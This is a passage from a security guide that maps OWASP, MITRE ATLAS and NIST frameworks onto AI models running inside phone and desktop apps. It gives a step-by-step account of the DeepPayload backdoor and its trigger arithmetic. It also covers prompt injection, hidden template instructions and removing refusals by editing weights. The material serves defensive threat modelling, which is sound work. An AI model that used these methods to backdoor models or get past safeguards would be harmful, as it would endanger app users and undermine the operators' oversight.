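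Input manipulation (ML01) is OWASP's name for attacks with adversarial examples. These attacks are easier when the model is inside an app than when it is on a server, because an attacker with the weights can compute gradients instead of estimating them from queries. Training the model to resist altered inputs still helps as much as it does on a server, since the resistance is in the weights. But monitoring for suspicious series of queries fails, because the attacker can develop the attack on their own device, where the operator can't see the queries.

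In model inversion (ML03), an attacker reconstructs typical training examples. In membership inference (ML04), the attacker works out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Both attacks also apply to models inside apps, where hiding the model's exact scores is a weaker defence. On a server, the operator can return only a label, which gives the attacker less to work with. Hiding the scores on a phone's screen has little effect if the attacker can run the model file and read every number it produces. The skin classifier's training data would be photographs of patients, so the operator has to address both attacks before release, for example by training in a way that limits what the weights retain about any one person.

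Model theft (ML05) is still a threat when the model runs inside an app, but most of the server controls do not carry over. RAND links hardware-based encryption of stored weights to four OWASP entries: model theft in both the LLM and machine-learning lists, supply-chain attacks, and model poisoning. That is reasonable to expect from one control in a data centre, but on a phone the encryption protects only the stored file.

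The check should include output integrity (ML09), which is easy to overlook. In this attack, someone changes the result after the model has computed it. On a server, that usually requires breaking into a system or a connection, but a phone's owner already controls the runtime and the app's code, so the entry also applies to models inside apps. For an age check, it probably matters more than ML01, because changing one number is less work than building a convincing adversarial face. Model poisoning (ML10), in which the attacker changes the model's weights, applies for the same reason.

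### Entries for language models

For an app with its own language model, the most important fact about the LLM list is that it has no category for model theft. As Real Python notes, the 2025 edition dropped that category, and the 2026 edition added no new ones. The 2025 text kept one form of theft, copying a model by querying it, under Unbounded Consumption. Covering only this form makes some sense for companies that rent access to a hosted model. But an operator that ships its own fine-tuned weights could go through all ten entries without considering that a user might copy the file. It has to turn to the Machine Learning Security Top 10 or the AI Exchange for guidance on model theft, even though its model is not a classifier.

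System Prompt Leakage is now called Hidden Context Exposure and is number eight on the OWASP list. SecureFlag explains that it covers retrieved text, tool descriptions and any other instructions that the app gives the model without showing the user. It becomes a security problem when that text contains secrets or shows an attacker how the app decides what to allow. SecureFlag advises assuming that people can discover hidden context. This is a sensible precaution on a server, where an attacker has to coax the model into repeating its instructions. The assumption is almost certainly true for an app that ships its prompt in the package, because an attacker can read the prompt without going through the model. Rules that forbid the model to repeat its prompt don't help in that case, so developers have to keep secrets out of it.

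Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth place to third, covers models that have more functions, permissions or independence than their task requires. It also applies to models inside apps, but phones complicate it because the operating system gives permissions to the whole app. If a user lets a messaging app read their contacts so that it can suggest recipients, code that the app's model calls can read the contacts too, even if the model only needs to summarise messages. The operator can limit this access by giving each tool a narrow function, such as "look up one named contact", and on Android by running risky parts in an isolated process that has no permissions of its own.

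Excessive Agency's new rank may owe less to evidence than it seems. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes it as the risk on which expert judgement and incident records agree most clearly. Invicti, however, says Sensitive Information Disclosure is the only entry on which the vote and the incident data fully agree. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection's top rank is based on more than the incident count. A team should base its priorities on its own map. Prompt injection applies whatever its rank, but it matters much more for an assistant that reads other people's emails than for one that only rewrites the user's own notes.

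Unbounded Consumption carries over changed, because the victim pays in battery and heat instead of money. Invicti describes the 2026 version as focused on "cost asymmetry", where a cheap request causes expensive work, and on the resources that reasoning models use. Suppose that a phone's battery holds 19 watt-hours and that the model adds 5 watts to the phone's power use while it runs. A reply that takes 30 seconds uses

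5 W × 30 s ÷ 3,600 s per hour ≈ 0.042 watt-hours,

or about 0.2% of the battery. A user wouldn't notice that. If a malicious document gets the assistant to repeat the work 100 times in the background, it uses about 22% of the battery in 50 minutes. The phone also slows its processor as it heats up, which affects every other app.

Whether a limit works depends on who causes the drain. A device owner who removes the limit mostly drains their own battery, so the operator can ignore that case. A stranger who sends a malicious document can't change the code on the recipient's phone, so a simple limit on the length and number of replies works well. If the app switches to a cloud model when the local one is unavailable, the operator pays for usage again, and an attacker who copies the app's credentials could run up costs on the operator's account. The operator then needs the usual limits on its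 server.

Most of the other entries need only small changes. Data and Model Poisoning includes malicious fine-tuning, so it applies to any adapter the operator gets from elsewhere. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses overlaps with insecure storage. Misinformation, which Invicti says ranked far higher in the incident data than in the vote, still applies, but the operator also has to measure errors in the small, quantised model that users will run, because results for the full-sized version may be better. Sensitive Information Disclosure matters less when the only person who can see the output already owns all the data, but it becomes serious again when the app shares its output or the model learned from other people's private data.

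### When the model calls tools

The agentic list runs from ASI01 to ASI10. According to Real Python, it covers risks such as goal hijacking and rogue agents that don't arise in a single exchange with a model. An app whose model only answers questions can skip it. For a local assistant that reads a calendar and sends messages, the entries on hijacked goals (ASI01), misused tools (ASI02) and poisoned memory (ASI06) apply. Insecure communication between agents (ASI07) and failures that spread between agents (ASI08) seldom matter in an app with a single agent, unless other assistants can call it.

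Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) also applies to apps, but in a different form. Guidance for companies tends to recommend giving each agent its own identity, so the logs show who did what. On a phone, the assistant normally acts as the user, through accounts the user has signed in to. A mail server then can't distinguish a message the user wrote from one the assistant sent after reading a malicious web page. Asking the user to approve each message partly solves this problem.

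The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes jailbreaks from agent escapes, which people often confuse. In a jailbreak, someone gets the model to ignore its safety rules while it stays within its allowed functions. In an agent escape, the agent uses tools or reaches data outside its assigned limits. The Exchange recommends preventing escape with access checks outside the model, so that a jailbroken agent still can't call a forbidden tool. In its example, after eight rounds of manipulation, an agent tries to list files it would have refused to touch in the first round, and a sandbox blocks the command.

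The Exchange places these checks at the backend, but a purely local app has no backend, so the operating system's permissions and the app's own code have to perform them. They can stop a malicious email from making the assistant delete files, but the phone's owner can get around them by altering the app's code. Any tool that acts on the operator's side, such as one that issues a refund, therefore also needs a check on the operator's server.

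Memory lasts longer than a conversation, so one successful attack can affect many later conversations. In the Exchange's example, a customer-support agent saves a summary of a false returns policy, and other agents repeat it to customers until someone finds and removes it. A phone assistant that saves a summary of a malicious email could repeat the error to only one user, but there may be no support team to notice. The Exchange recommends recording where each memory came from and checking it before use. Both controls work on a device, but they take up some storage and reduce speed.

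### One weakness under two names

Teams that check an app against both a mobile list and an AI list will find the same problem twice. If the mobile and AI teams write separate reports, the operator may fix one finding and leave the duplicate open, or count one weakness as two.

| Weakness | In the Mobile Top 10 | In the AI documents |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the model out of the app | M7 Insufficient Binary Protections | ML05 Model Theft; direct runtime model leak (AI Exchange) |
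| Someone alters the model file in the app | M7 Insufficient Binary Protections | ML10 Model Poisoning; direct runtime model poisoning (AI Exchange) |
| The app trusts the model's reply | M4 Insufficient Input/Output Validation | LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling |
| A system prompt contains a password | M1 Improper Credential Usage | LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure |
| Others can read the retrieval store | M9 Insecure Data Storage | LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
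| A supplier's model or library is unsafe | M2 Inadequate Supply Chain Security | ML06 AI Supply Chain Attacks; LLM04:2026 Supply Chain |

The two names often lead to different fixes. A developer working from M7 would turn to obfuscation and tamper checks, while a data scientist working from ML05 would turn to watermarking, which hides a mark in the model that helps its owner prove a copy is stolen. A valuable model may need both. SANS describes a shared taxonomy, built on the open-source platform OpenCRE, that links terms and controls across security standards. It is still in beta, but it can save a team from matching every entry by hand.

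Some problems have no entry in either family of lists. ML01 covers adversarial examples and M7 covers unpacking the app, but neither list has an entry for an attacker who combines the two by perfecting an input offline on one copy and then using it against everyone who has the same model. Both also lack entries for a model that changes without the operator's knowledge, as happens when Apple or Google updates the one built into the phone, and for old copies that stay in use after the operator has withdrawn the model. The team should write its own entries for these problems and record that they don't come from OWASP.

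### Controls from the AI Exchange

The AI Exchange sorts threats into those that arise during development, through ordinary use of the model, or through attacks on the running system. These categories help separate two kinds of theft that ML05 combines. Rebuilding a model from its answers is theft through use, while taking the weights from storage or memory is what the Exchange calls a direct runtime model leak. Watching the device's response times, power use or electromagnetic emissions for clues to the model's structure also counts as a leak, even if the attacker never gets the whole model.

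According to the Exchange, the harm from stealing a model that isn't already public goes beyond lost intellectual property, because the thief can use the copy to prepare further attacks without facing rate limits, access controls or detection. Three of the Exchange's own controls, MONITOR USE, RATE LIMIT and MODEL ACCESS CONTROL, therefore stop working once someone has a copy. For a model bundled with an app, they fail from the day of release against anyone who has the app. They keep some value for a model supplied by the operating system, because the operating system's maker can limit how often an app calls it.

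RUNTIME MODEL INTEGRITY means protecting the stored weights with access controls, checksums or encryption. This protection is limited in an app. A checksum will catch a damaged download or a model that another program has replaced, but the device's owner can remove the check along with the original model. RUNTIME MODEL CONFIDENTIALITY has the same limit, and so does MODEL OBFUSCATION, which stores the model in a deliberately confusing form to slow down someone who already has the file.

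The Exchange describes a TEE as potentially "highly effective" for protecting a running model, including from side-channel attacks. That assessment is more optimistic than the research that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, which includes many successful attacks on such hardware. An app's operator also has to accept whatever protected hardware its users' phones contain. As a further control against side channels, an app can add random delays, although they make the model slower. Another control, shielding the hardware against electromagnetic leaks, isn't available to the operator because it doesn't make the phone.

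The ENCODE MODEL OUTPUT control applies fully to mobile and desktop apps. It converts the model's text so that the app displays any code in it instead of running it. The control takes almost no effort, needs no secrets and protects users from other people's content, so it is a good place to start.

### What a verification standard adds

A Top 10 raises awareness but can't prove that an app is secure, partly because it covers only ten risks. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that the LLM list is intentionally incomplete. The list has no entry on model theft, for example, so an app checked only against it could still be vulnerable to that attack. The entries are also too broad to serve as pass-or-fail tests. An operator that says it has addressed Excessive Agency might have removed six unnecessary tools, or it might have added a line to the system prompt asking the model to be careful.

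A verification standard turns such risks into statements that a tester can find true or false. OWASP's *Preface* to a draft of AISVS requires each item to be verifiable by testing, inspection or audit, and limits the standard to risks specific to AI. According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the chapter on agents covers limits on how much an agent may do, automatic cut-offs, human approval for high-impact actions, isolated tools and a way to stop the agent altogether. All of these make sense on a phone, and the limits and cut-offs are also the natural controls for the battery problem.

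The draft contained items written for devices. OWASP's *AI Security Controls Inventory* lists encrypting a model stored on a phone and decrypting it only in a trusted runtime (4.8.9), keeping keys in hardware such as Apple's Secure Enclave or the Android Keystore (4.8.8), and isolating processes, memory and files on the device (4.8.7). These items are useful as a checklist, but a team shouldn't cite their numbers as requirements of version 1.0. The finished standard has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, while a conference session listed by OWASP (2026) for June still described more than 400 in 14. Items kept from the draft may also have new numbers. For example, the rule that agents' credentials must rotate was 9.4.4 in the draft and is now C9.4.3. The place to look for device requirements in version 1.0 is chapter 4, on infrastructure, configuration and deployment.

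The item on encrypted models also shows the limits of verification. A tester can unpack the app, try to open the model file and record a pass if it is unreadable. That proves the operator encrypted the file, but the tester needs a separate test to check whether an attacker with a rooted phone can copy the decrypted weights from memory. A pass also applies only to the version of the app and model that the tester examined.

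Monitoring requirements are the hardest to adapt. The draft called for logging prompts and responses with the user's identity. An operator that sends those logs to its server gives up the privacy that was probably its reason for running the model locally. Guidance on edge AI from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests a better set of records: hashes of the model and firmware, attestation results, device state and model usage statistics. These can show that a model has changed without revealing what the user typed. However, an altered app can send a false hash, so the operator should give more weight to attestation than to anything the app reports about itself.

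OWASP assigns each AISVS requirement to one of three levels. Level 1 is for all AI applications, Level 2 is for products that face customers or process personal data, and Level 3 is for safety-critical systems and other high-value targets. A photo filter might need only Level 1 if it stores no data, while a skin-cancer checker belongs at Level 3. Running the model locally doesn't justify a lower level. If a requirement can't apply, such as a query limit on a model that anyone can copy, the team should record it as inapplicable and give the reason, because counting it as a pass would hide the remaining risk.

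### Desktop apps

Desktop apps have no standard as well established as MASVS. OWASP hosts a Desktop App Security Top 10 and a Thick Client Application Security Verification Standard (TASVS), which covers programs that do much of their work on the user's computer. Both are smaller projects than their mobile counterparts, so they work better as checklists than as the sole basis for an audit.

A desktop team can assemble most of what it needs from other standards. AISVS covers the AI. OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) was written for web applications, but it also applies to parts of many desktop apps, since they often display web pages in a built-in browser and a local model server is a web service. The AISVS draft also required blocking DNS rebinding by checking which site a request comes from and which host name it addresses. The requirement applied to servers that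 use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, but the same check suits a local model server. *OWASP’s 2026 LLM Top 10, Translated for Self-Hosted AI* (2026) explains the LLM list for people who run models at home with Ollama, whose situation is close to that of a desktop user with a local server.

MASVS can fill some of the remaining gaps, but its storage controls must be applied more strictly where no sandbox protects the app's folder. Encrypting the chat history with Windows' built-in data protection helps if someone steals the disk or another user signs in, but by default, malware running under the user's own account can use Windows to decrypt it. The macOS keychain can restrict a key to particular programs, so an app's Windows and Mac versions may deserve different verdicts on M9.

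## Tracing attack paths with MITRE ATLAS

OWASP's lists describe weaknesses one at a time, but an attacker usually has to exploit several in a row. For example, to make another driver's app misread a stop sign, an attacker must get the model, alter it, put the altered copy on that driver's phone and then place something on the road. If the operator blocks one of these steps and the attacker has no way around it, the attack fails. MITRE's ATLAS gives each step a number and a description, so a team can write down the path and look for steps it can block.

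### How ATLAS is organised

The ATLAS matrix has a column for each tactic, or attacker's goal, with techniques listed underneath. Some techniques have sub-techniques. For example, Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) includes Modify AI Model Architecture (AML.T0018.001). ATLAS also contains mitigations (numbers beginning with AML.M) and case studies (AML.CS). Each case study breaks an incident or research attack into a sequence of techniques.

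The MITRE ATLAS (2026) data file for release 2026.07 lists 16 tactics. Two are specific to AI: AI Model Access, which covers ways of reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as crafting a misleading input. The other 14 have counterparts in ATT&CK, such as Initial Access, Persistence and Impact, but their ID numbers don't match. AML.TA0001 is AI Attack Staging, while TA0001 in ATT&CK is Initial Access, so a threat register should always keep the AML prefix.

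ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025, MITRE counted 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, for a total of 112. The training company EC-Council gives a total of 170 for August 2026, along with 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. AICSR's copy of release 2026.05 lists only 101 techniques, probably because it leaves out sub-techniques.

Each technique has one or more platform labels: Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI or Enterprise. None distinguishes a phone from a data centre. Filtering by these labels can also hide useful entries. For example, AML.T0004, Search Application Repositories, covers attackers who search Google Play and other app stores for apps that contain AI, but MITRE labels it only as Enterprise. A team that filters for Predictive AI because its app contains a classifier won't see it.

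Since September 2025, ATLAS has also given each technique a maturity level, which shows how strong the evidence for its use is. Feasible means the technique has worked in research, Demonstrated means it has worked in a red-team exercise or against a realistic system, and Realized means real attackers have used it in an incident.

### How DeepPayload adds a backdoor to a compiled model

The most useful case study for app teams is AML.CS0013, "Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning Models in Mobile Apps", which was added to MITRE ATLAS in October 2021 (MITRE ATLAS, *October 2021*, 2021). It is based on *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021), which describes a way to add a backdoor to a finished model without retraining it.

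Earlier backdoor attacks changed a model's weights through training. This is hard with a model taken from an app, because the attacker has no training data and the file stores the weights in a form meant only for computing outputs. DeepPayload instead adds new parts alongside the original model and leaves its weights unchanged. The attacker needs the model file, which is usually called white-box access, but Li and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker needn't understand the original model.

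In ordinary software, a backdoor can be a simple "if" statement: if the message contains a secret word, do something harmful. Neural networks have no "if" statements, only arithmetic that runs on every input. Li and colleagues built an equivalent from operations that common model formats already support. Let f(x) be the original model's output for a picture x, t the output the attacker wants, and g(x) the probability that the trigger is in the picture, as estimated by a small added network called the trigger detector. The choice between the two outputs can then be written as

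m = sign(relu(g(x) − 0.5))

output = m × t + (1 − m) × f(x).

The relu operation turns negative numbers into 0, and sign turns any positive number into 1. So m is 1 if the detector's estimate is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model distinguishes cats from dogs, and the attacker wants it to answer "dog" whenever a red warning icon appears. The original model scores a photograph of a cat as 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, while the attacker's chosen output is 0.01 for cat and 0.99 for dog. If the detector gives 0.8 for the icon, m is 1 and the app receives the attacker's output. If the detector gives 0.2, m is 0 and the app receives the original, correct output.

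The attacker can train the detector without seeing the model it will be added to. Li and colleagues started with five photographs of each trigger and pasted them into 13,394 public images at random sizes, angles and brightness levels. They also pasted other objects into the same images so that the detector wouldn't react to every pasted object. Training took about an hour. The detector uses the strongest response from anywhere in the picture, so the trigger can be small and off-centre. The detector has only 30,625 weights, compared with about 3.5 million in MobileNetV2, a common image classifier for phones.

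The attacker then:

1. Unpacks the app and converts the model file into a graph of its operations.
2. Finds the input, which has no operation before it, and the output, which has none after it.
3. Adds an operation that resizes the picture to 160 by 160 pixels and passes it to the detector.
4. Adds the attacker's chosen output and the arithmetic that selects between the two outputs.
5. Gives the new output the old one's name, converts the graph back into a model file and puts it in the app.

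The app's own code stays the same. Li and colleagues uploaded their altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, and none of the programs reported a problem.

### What the 2021 tests found

To test the detector on realistic pictures, Li and colleagues asked 30 people to take 12 photographs each, with four of indoor scenes, four of outdoor scenes and four portraits. In each group of four, one photograph had no trigger and the other three each contained a different trigger.

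| Trigger | Detected when present | Correct when it reported a trigger | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten letter "T" | 58.1% | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

The best trigger, an icon, set off the backdoor in about 89% of the photographs that contained it. The paper's headline success rate of 93.5% is the overall accuracy for this trigger, which also counts photographs without the icon where the backdoor correctly did nothing. Out of 100 photographs with the icon and 100 without, the detector would find about 89 icons and raise about 2 false alarms, making 187 correct decisions out of 200. Less conspicuous triggers did worse, although an attacker can improve the odds by choosing the trigger's size, angle and lighting.

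Li and colleagues also added the backdoor to five well-known image models and tested them on 2,000 ordinary pictures. False alarms, which replaced the model's answer with the attacker's, lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, a drop few users would notice.

The backdoor added at most 1.3 milliseconds per picture, on a model that took 191.7 milliseconds without it. Li and colleagues measured these times on a server's processor, so a phone might take longer. The relative increase, at most 3.1%, is a better guide to the delay on a phone.

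To see how many real apps were vulnerable, Li and colleagues collected 43,507 Android apps and found 116 that contained a TensorFlow or TFLite model. Their automated tool replaced the model in 54 of them, or 46.6%. They counted an attack as successful if the altered app ran without crashing, so the study doesn't show that the trigger worked in all 54. The 54 included a payment app with over 100 million downloads and a skin-cancer detector with over 5,000.

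Li and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor's effect in three kinds of app. A traffic-sign app read a stop sign with a sticker on it as "no stopping". A face-recognition app mistook one person for another. An app that reads banknotes aloud for blind people identified a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.

The attack failed on the other 62 apps for four reasons:

- 34 apps resisted repackaging, for example by checking the developer's signature and crashing if it was wrong.
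- The tool couldn't decode the models in 18 apps.
- The models in 8 apps took inputs other than colour pictures.
- The models in 2 apps used an incompatible number format.

Only the first group had a defence. The tool failed on the other 28 apps because it was incomplete, and a better one might have raised the total to 82 of the 116 apps, or 71%. These results are from 2021 and cover models packaged inside Android apps, so they don't show how many apps are vulnerable today.

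### The attack as a chain of ATLAS techniques

The table shows the path in the terms of release 2026.07.

| What the attacker does | ATLAS technique | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches an app store for apps with AI | AML.T0004 Search Application Repositories | Reconnaissance | Demonstrated |
| 2. Downloads an app and takes out the model | AML.T0002.001 Models | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
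| 3. Has the model's structure and weights | AML.T0044 Full AI Model Access | AI Model Access | Demonstrated |
| 4. Builds the trigger detector and the arithmetic that selects the output | AML.T0017.000 Adversarial AI Attacks | Resource Development | Demonstrated |
| 5. Adds them to the model | AML.T0018.001 Modify AI Model Architecture | Persistence | Demonstrated |
| 6. Checks that the altered app works | AML.T0042 Verify Attack | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
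| 7. Gets the altered app onto the victim's phone | AML.T0010.003 Model (supply chain) | Initial Access | Realized |
| 8. Puts the trigger where the camera will see it | AML.T0043.004 Insert Backdoor Trigger; AML.T0041 Physical Environment Access | AI Attack Staging; AI Model Access | Demonstrated |
| 9. Makes the app give the wrong answer | AML.T0015 Evade AI Model | Impact | Realized |

The case for a real-world attack is weakest at the seventh step, because Li and colleagues didn't try to get their altered apps onto anyone else's phone. MITRE rates the supply-chain technique as Realized because of other incidents, which don't show that anyone has distributed an app altered in this way. A path is only as well proven as its least proven step, so this one is Demonstrated at most.

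Drawing the path also helps a team decide where to focus. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE analyzed incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous human supervision. MITRE matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques, drew the sequence and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. In the traffic-sign attack, the chokepoint is delivery. The operator can't stop an attacker from altering a copy, but it can make the altered copy harder to spread, for instance by asking app stores to remove fakes.

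When the attacker is the device's owner, as with the age check, the attack path has no delivery step and needs no hidden trigger. The best remaining place to stop the attack is the operator's server, before it accepts the result. One ATLAS path may therefore need two versions, one for device owners and one for outside attackers.

### Adding ATT&CK for phones and desktops

ATLAS covers the attack steps that involve the model, and ATT&CK covers most of the rest. MITRE ATLAS's *ATLAS Data* (2021) describes the techniques in the two knowledge bases as complementary. Some techniques also overlap. For example, AML.T0037 (Data from Local System) is the ATLAS version of ATT&CK's T1005, so listing them as separate threats in a register would count the same threat twice.

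The links from ATLAS to ATT&CK are less useful to phone teams because they lead to the Enterprise matrix, from which MITRE originally imported ATLAS's general tactics. Phone teams have to find the Mobile counterparts themselves, such as that matrix's own version of Data from Local System (T1533). The links can also go out of date. MITRE split Enterprise's Defense Evasion tactic in two in April 2026, but ATLAS 2026.07 still has a single tactic with that name. It is therefore safer to connect the two frameworks by technique number than by tactic.

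| Step | Phone (Mobile matrix) | Desktop (Enterprise matrix) |
|---|---|---|
| Get an altered app or malware onto the device | Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means | T1204.002 Malicious File |
| Make it look genuine | T1655 Masquerading | T1036 Masquerading |
| Read the model or the app's data | T1409 Stored Application Data | T1005 Data from Local System |
| Intercept a model during download | T1638 Adversary-in-the-Middle | T1557 Adversary-in-the-Middle |
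| Change the stored model | T1641 Data Manipulation | T1565.001 Stored Data Manipulation |

ATT&CK's mobile entry for delivery fits the missing step in the DeepPayload path better than ATLAS's supply-chain technique, which mostly covers organisations that download a compromised public model. MITRE restored the mobile entry in October 2026. It had last appeared in version 11 of ATT&CK, so a team still using version 19 won't find it.

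A desktop attack path might begin when a user opens a fake installer (T1204.002). The malware runs under the user's account, finds a local assistant's folder (T1005) and replaces the model file (T1565.001). In the new file, the attacker has changed the instructions that accompany every request (AML.T0018.003). The assistant loads this file the next time it starts (AML.T0011.000). The model later follows the hidden instructions and uses a tool to send out a document (AML.T0053).

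On a phone, the sandbox normally stops malware from replacing another app's model. The attacker would have to root the phone, persuade the user to install an altered app or find a model outside the sandbox. Li and colleagues point out that some apps keep models in external storage, where a malicious app could look for them, and that an attacker could intercept a model that an app downloads. The team should draw a separate path for each route that its app leaves open, because a control on one route may not block the others.

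ATT&CK has less material for phones than for enterprise systems. MITRE counts 13 mitigations and 3 campaigns (documented series of attacks) in the Mobile matrix, compared with 44 and 57 in Enterprise. The small number of campaigns is only weak evidence that phones are safer, because defenders also see less of what happens on them. In its October 2026 release, MITRE adjusted its advice on detecting mobile attacks because Android and iOS limit what defenders can observe.

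### Which parts carry over to a model on a device

Some ATLAS entries already cover AI on devices, so they apply to models inside apps unchanged. The description of Initial Access mentions mobile and edge devices with onboard AI. Verify Attack (AML.T0042) includes testing an attack once on an offline copy of a model and then using it against many devices that run the same model.

Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) also applies here, but it comes much earlier in the path because an attacker can get an unencrypted bundled model just by downloading the app. A team should therefore start most of its paths with AML.T0044 already achieved, then ask what the attacker could do next and who would be harmed. If the operator has encrypted the model, the team can draw one path where the encryption holds and another where it fails.

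An attacker who has the model's weights doesn't need to train an imitation of the model (AML.T0005), copy it through thousands of queries (AML.T0024.002) or develop adversarial examples without seeing its internals (AML.T0043.001). These techniques are relevant if the encryption keeps the weights secret, or if the app uses a model that the attacker can query but not read.

A few ATLAS entries need rewording for local models. ATLAS lists membership inference and model inversion under Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024), so a team whose app has no such API may wrongly conclude that these attacks don't apply. LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) covers changes to a model's weights as well as prompts. Users can only try prompts on a model that runs on a server, but the owner of a phone or computer may be able to permanently remove a local model's refusals by editing its weights.

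The mitigations are harder to adapt. Model Distribution Methods (AML.M0017) advises operators to consider serving models from the cloud, because putting them on edge devices gives attackers more access. Cloud serving would prevent theft of the model file, but it replaces the on-device design instead of securing it. An operator that needs the app to work offline, or has promised that photographs will stay on the phone, can't follow the advice without giving up that feature.

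AML.M0017 is still worth considering before development starts, because the operator may find that only part of the feature has to run locally. A shopping app, for example, could recognise products on the phone and calculate discounts on a server. If the operator decides to ship the model anyway, they should record in the register who accepted the risk and why. Marking the mitigation as "not applicable" would hide that decision.

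Restrict Number of AI Model Queries (AML.M0004) and AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) are much less effective when the model runs on the user's device, as are OWASP's rate limits and monitoring. They remain useful for any part of the feature that runs on a server.

Model Hardening (AML.M0003), which makes a model more resistant to misleading inputs, also works for models inside apps because the operator does it before release. Code Signing (AML.M0013) and Verify AI Artifacts (AML.M0014) partly apply. A signature check can stop an automated attack, as it did in the 34 apps that blocked Li and colleagues' tool, but a more patient attacker can remove the check.

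D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, does not yet list any defences against AML.T0044. It connects attacks to defences through the files, processes and other digital objects that both involve, and D3FEND's *Full AI Model Access* lists no such objects for this technique.

### Whether the 2025 and 2026 additions help app teams

Most recent work on ATLAS concerns agents and language models. Cunningham and Dotter report that one phase of work with industry produced new techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. These additions are of little use to a team whose only model is a skin-cancer classifier. Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002), added in April 2025, does apply to classifiers, but mainly when the team gets its model from someone else in a format that can contain program code.

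Teams with a local language model gain much more. The most useful addition may be Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), from July 2026. GGUF, llama.cpp's model format, can store the template that combines the app's instructions with the user's text. An attacker who edits this template can add hidden instructions to every request without changing the weights, so an integrity check has to cover the whole file.

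Several other entries describe problems that are common on phones and desktops:

- MITRE extended Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) in July 2026 to cover templates, settings and preprocessing code that come with a model. Such a file can be harmful even if the runtime has no software bug.
- Malicious Link (AML.T0011.003), from January 2026, includes the example of an agent that accepts connections from any website because it doesn't check where they come from. A local model server can have the same weakness.
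- AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0002.002), from April 2026, covers files that list an agent's tools, instructions and credentials. MITRE wrote it about publicly accessible files, but on a desktop, malware can often read the private ones too.
- AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) now covers agents that open other apps through deep links, which are links that lead to a particular screen or action in an app. This may bypass the usual request for the user's confirmation.

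The last entry matters even if an operator's app contains no agent, because someone else's assistant could open the app through a deep link. The operator should list the app's deep links and require confirmation for any that send, buy or delete something.

Other additions fit less well. Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) gained three sub-techniques in March 2026, but MITRE says it mainly targets pay-per-use cloud services. One of them, Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001), mentions inputs designed to use as much energy as possible, so it can describe attacks that drain a phone's battery. AI Service Proxies (AML.T0008.005) covers companies that resell access to hosted models and can be left out for an app that uses only a local model.

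### Separating laboratory attacks from observed ones

The maturity levels can stop a team from treating every published attack as equally urgent. The table gives some examples for apps.

| Maturity in release 2026.07 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Realized | Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000); Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002); Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002); direct prompt injection (AML.T0051.000) |
| Demonstrated | Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044); Modify AI Model Architecture (AML.T0018.001); Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003); indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) |
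| Feasible | Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000); Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001); Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001) |

A team should use the sub-technique's level where there is one. MITRE rates Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) as Realized, but rates the sub-technique that matches DeepPayload as only Demonstrated. Copying the parent's level into the register would make it look as if criminals were already adding trigger detectors to models.

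The maturity levels describe evidence from all kinds of AI systems, so they can be misleading for a particular app. Extract AI Model is rated Realized, but ATLAS defines it as copying a model through repeated queries, which is unnecessary if the model file is in the app package. Full AI Model Access is rated only Demonstrated, yet anyone who can unpack an app can achieve it if the model is unencrypted. A low maturity level can also reflect a lack of reports about offline attacks.

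The register should therefore have separate columns for MITRE's maturity level and the team's own estimate of how easy the attack would be on its app. For a bundled, unencrypted model, AML.T0044 would be "Demonstrated" in the first column and "needs only a copy of the app" in the second. The team can test its estimate in an afternoon by downloading its own app from the store and trying to extract the model.

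## Classifying attacks and choosing controls with NIST's documents

A team that has drawn its attack paths still has to choose controls, put someone in charge of each, and decide who accepts the remaining risk. NIST covers these jobs in separate documents, some of which are still drafts.

| Document | Use it to | State |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2, adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Classify an attack | Final, March 2025 |
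| AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) | Assign responsibility | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Choose which security outcomes come first | Initial preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| Control overlays for AI (IR 8605 series) | Choose and adapt controls | Concept paper and one annotated outline |
| SP 800-53 | Look up a control's full text | Final, release 5.2.0 |
| SP 800-218A | Develop a model securely | Final, July 2024 |
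| SP 800-163, revision 1 | Vet a mobile app before people install it | Final, April 2019 |

Whether a document is a draft or final matters when a contract or an audit refers to it. An operator can borrow ideas from a draft but shouldn't claim to conform to it. The overlays are the furthest from completion. In a workshop outline, NIST (2026) planned to finish a series of five reports in 2027, with drafts of the first two due by the third quarter of the US fiscal year (April to June 2026). On 20 October, NIST's project page still listed only the concept paper and the outline.

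### What each document contributes

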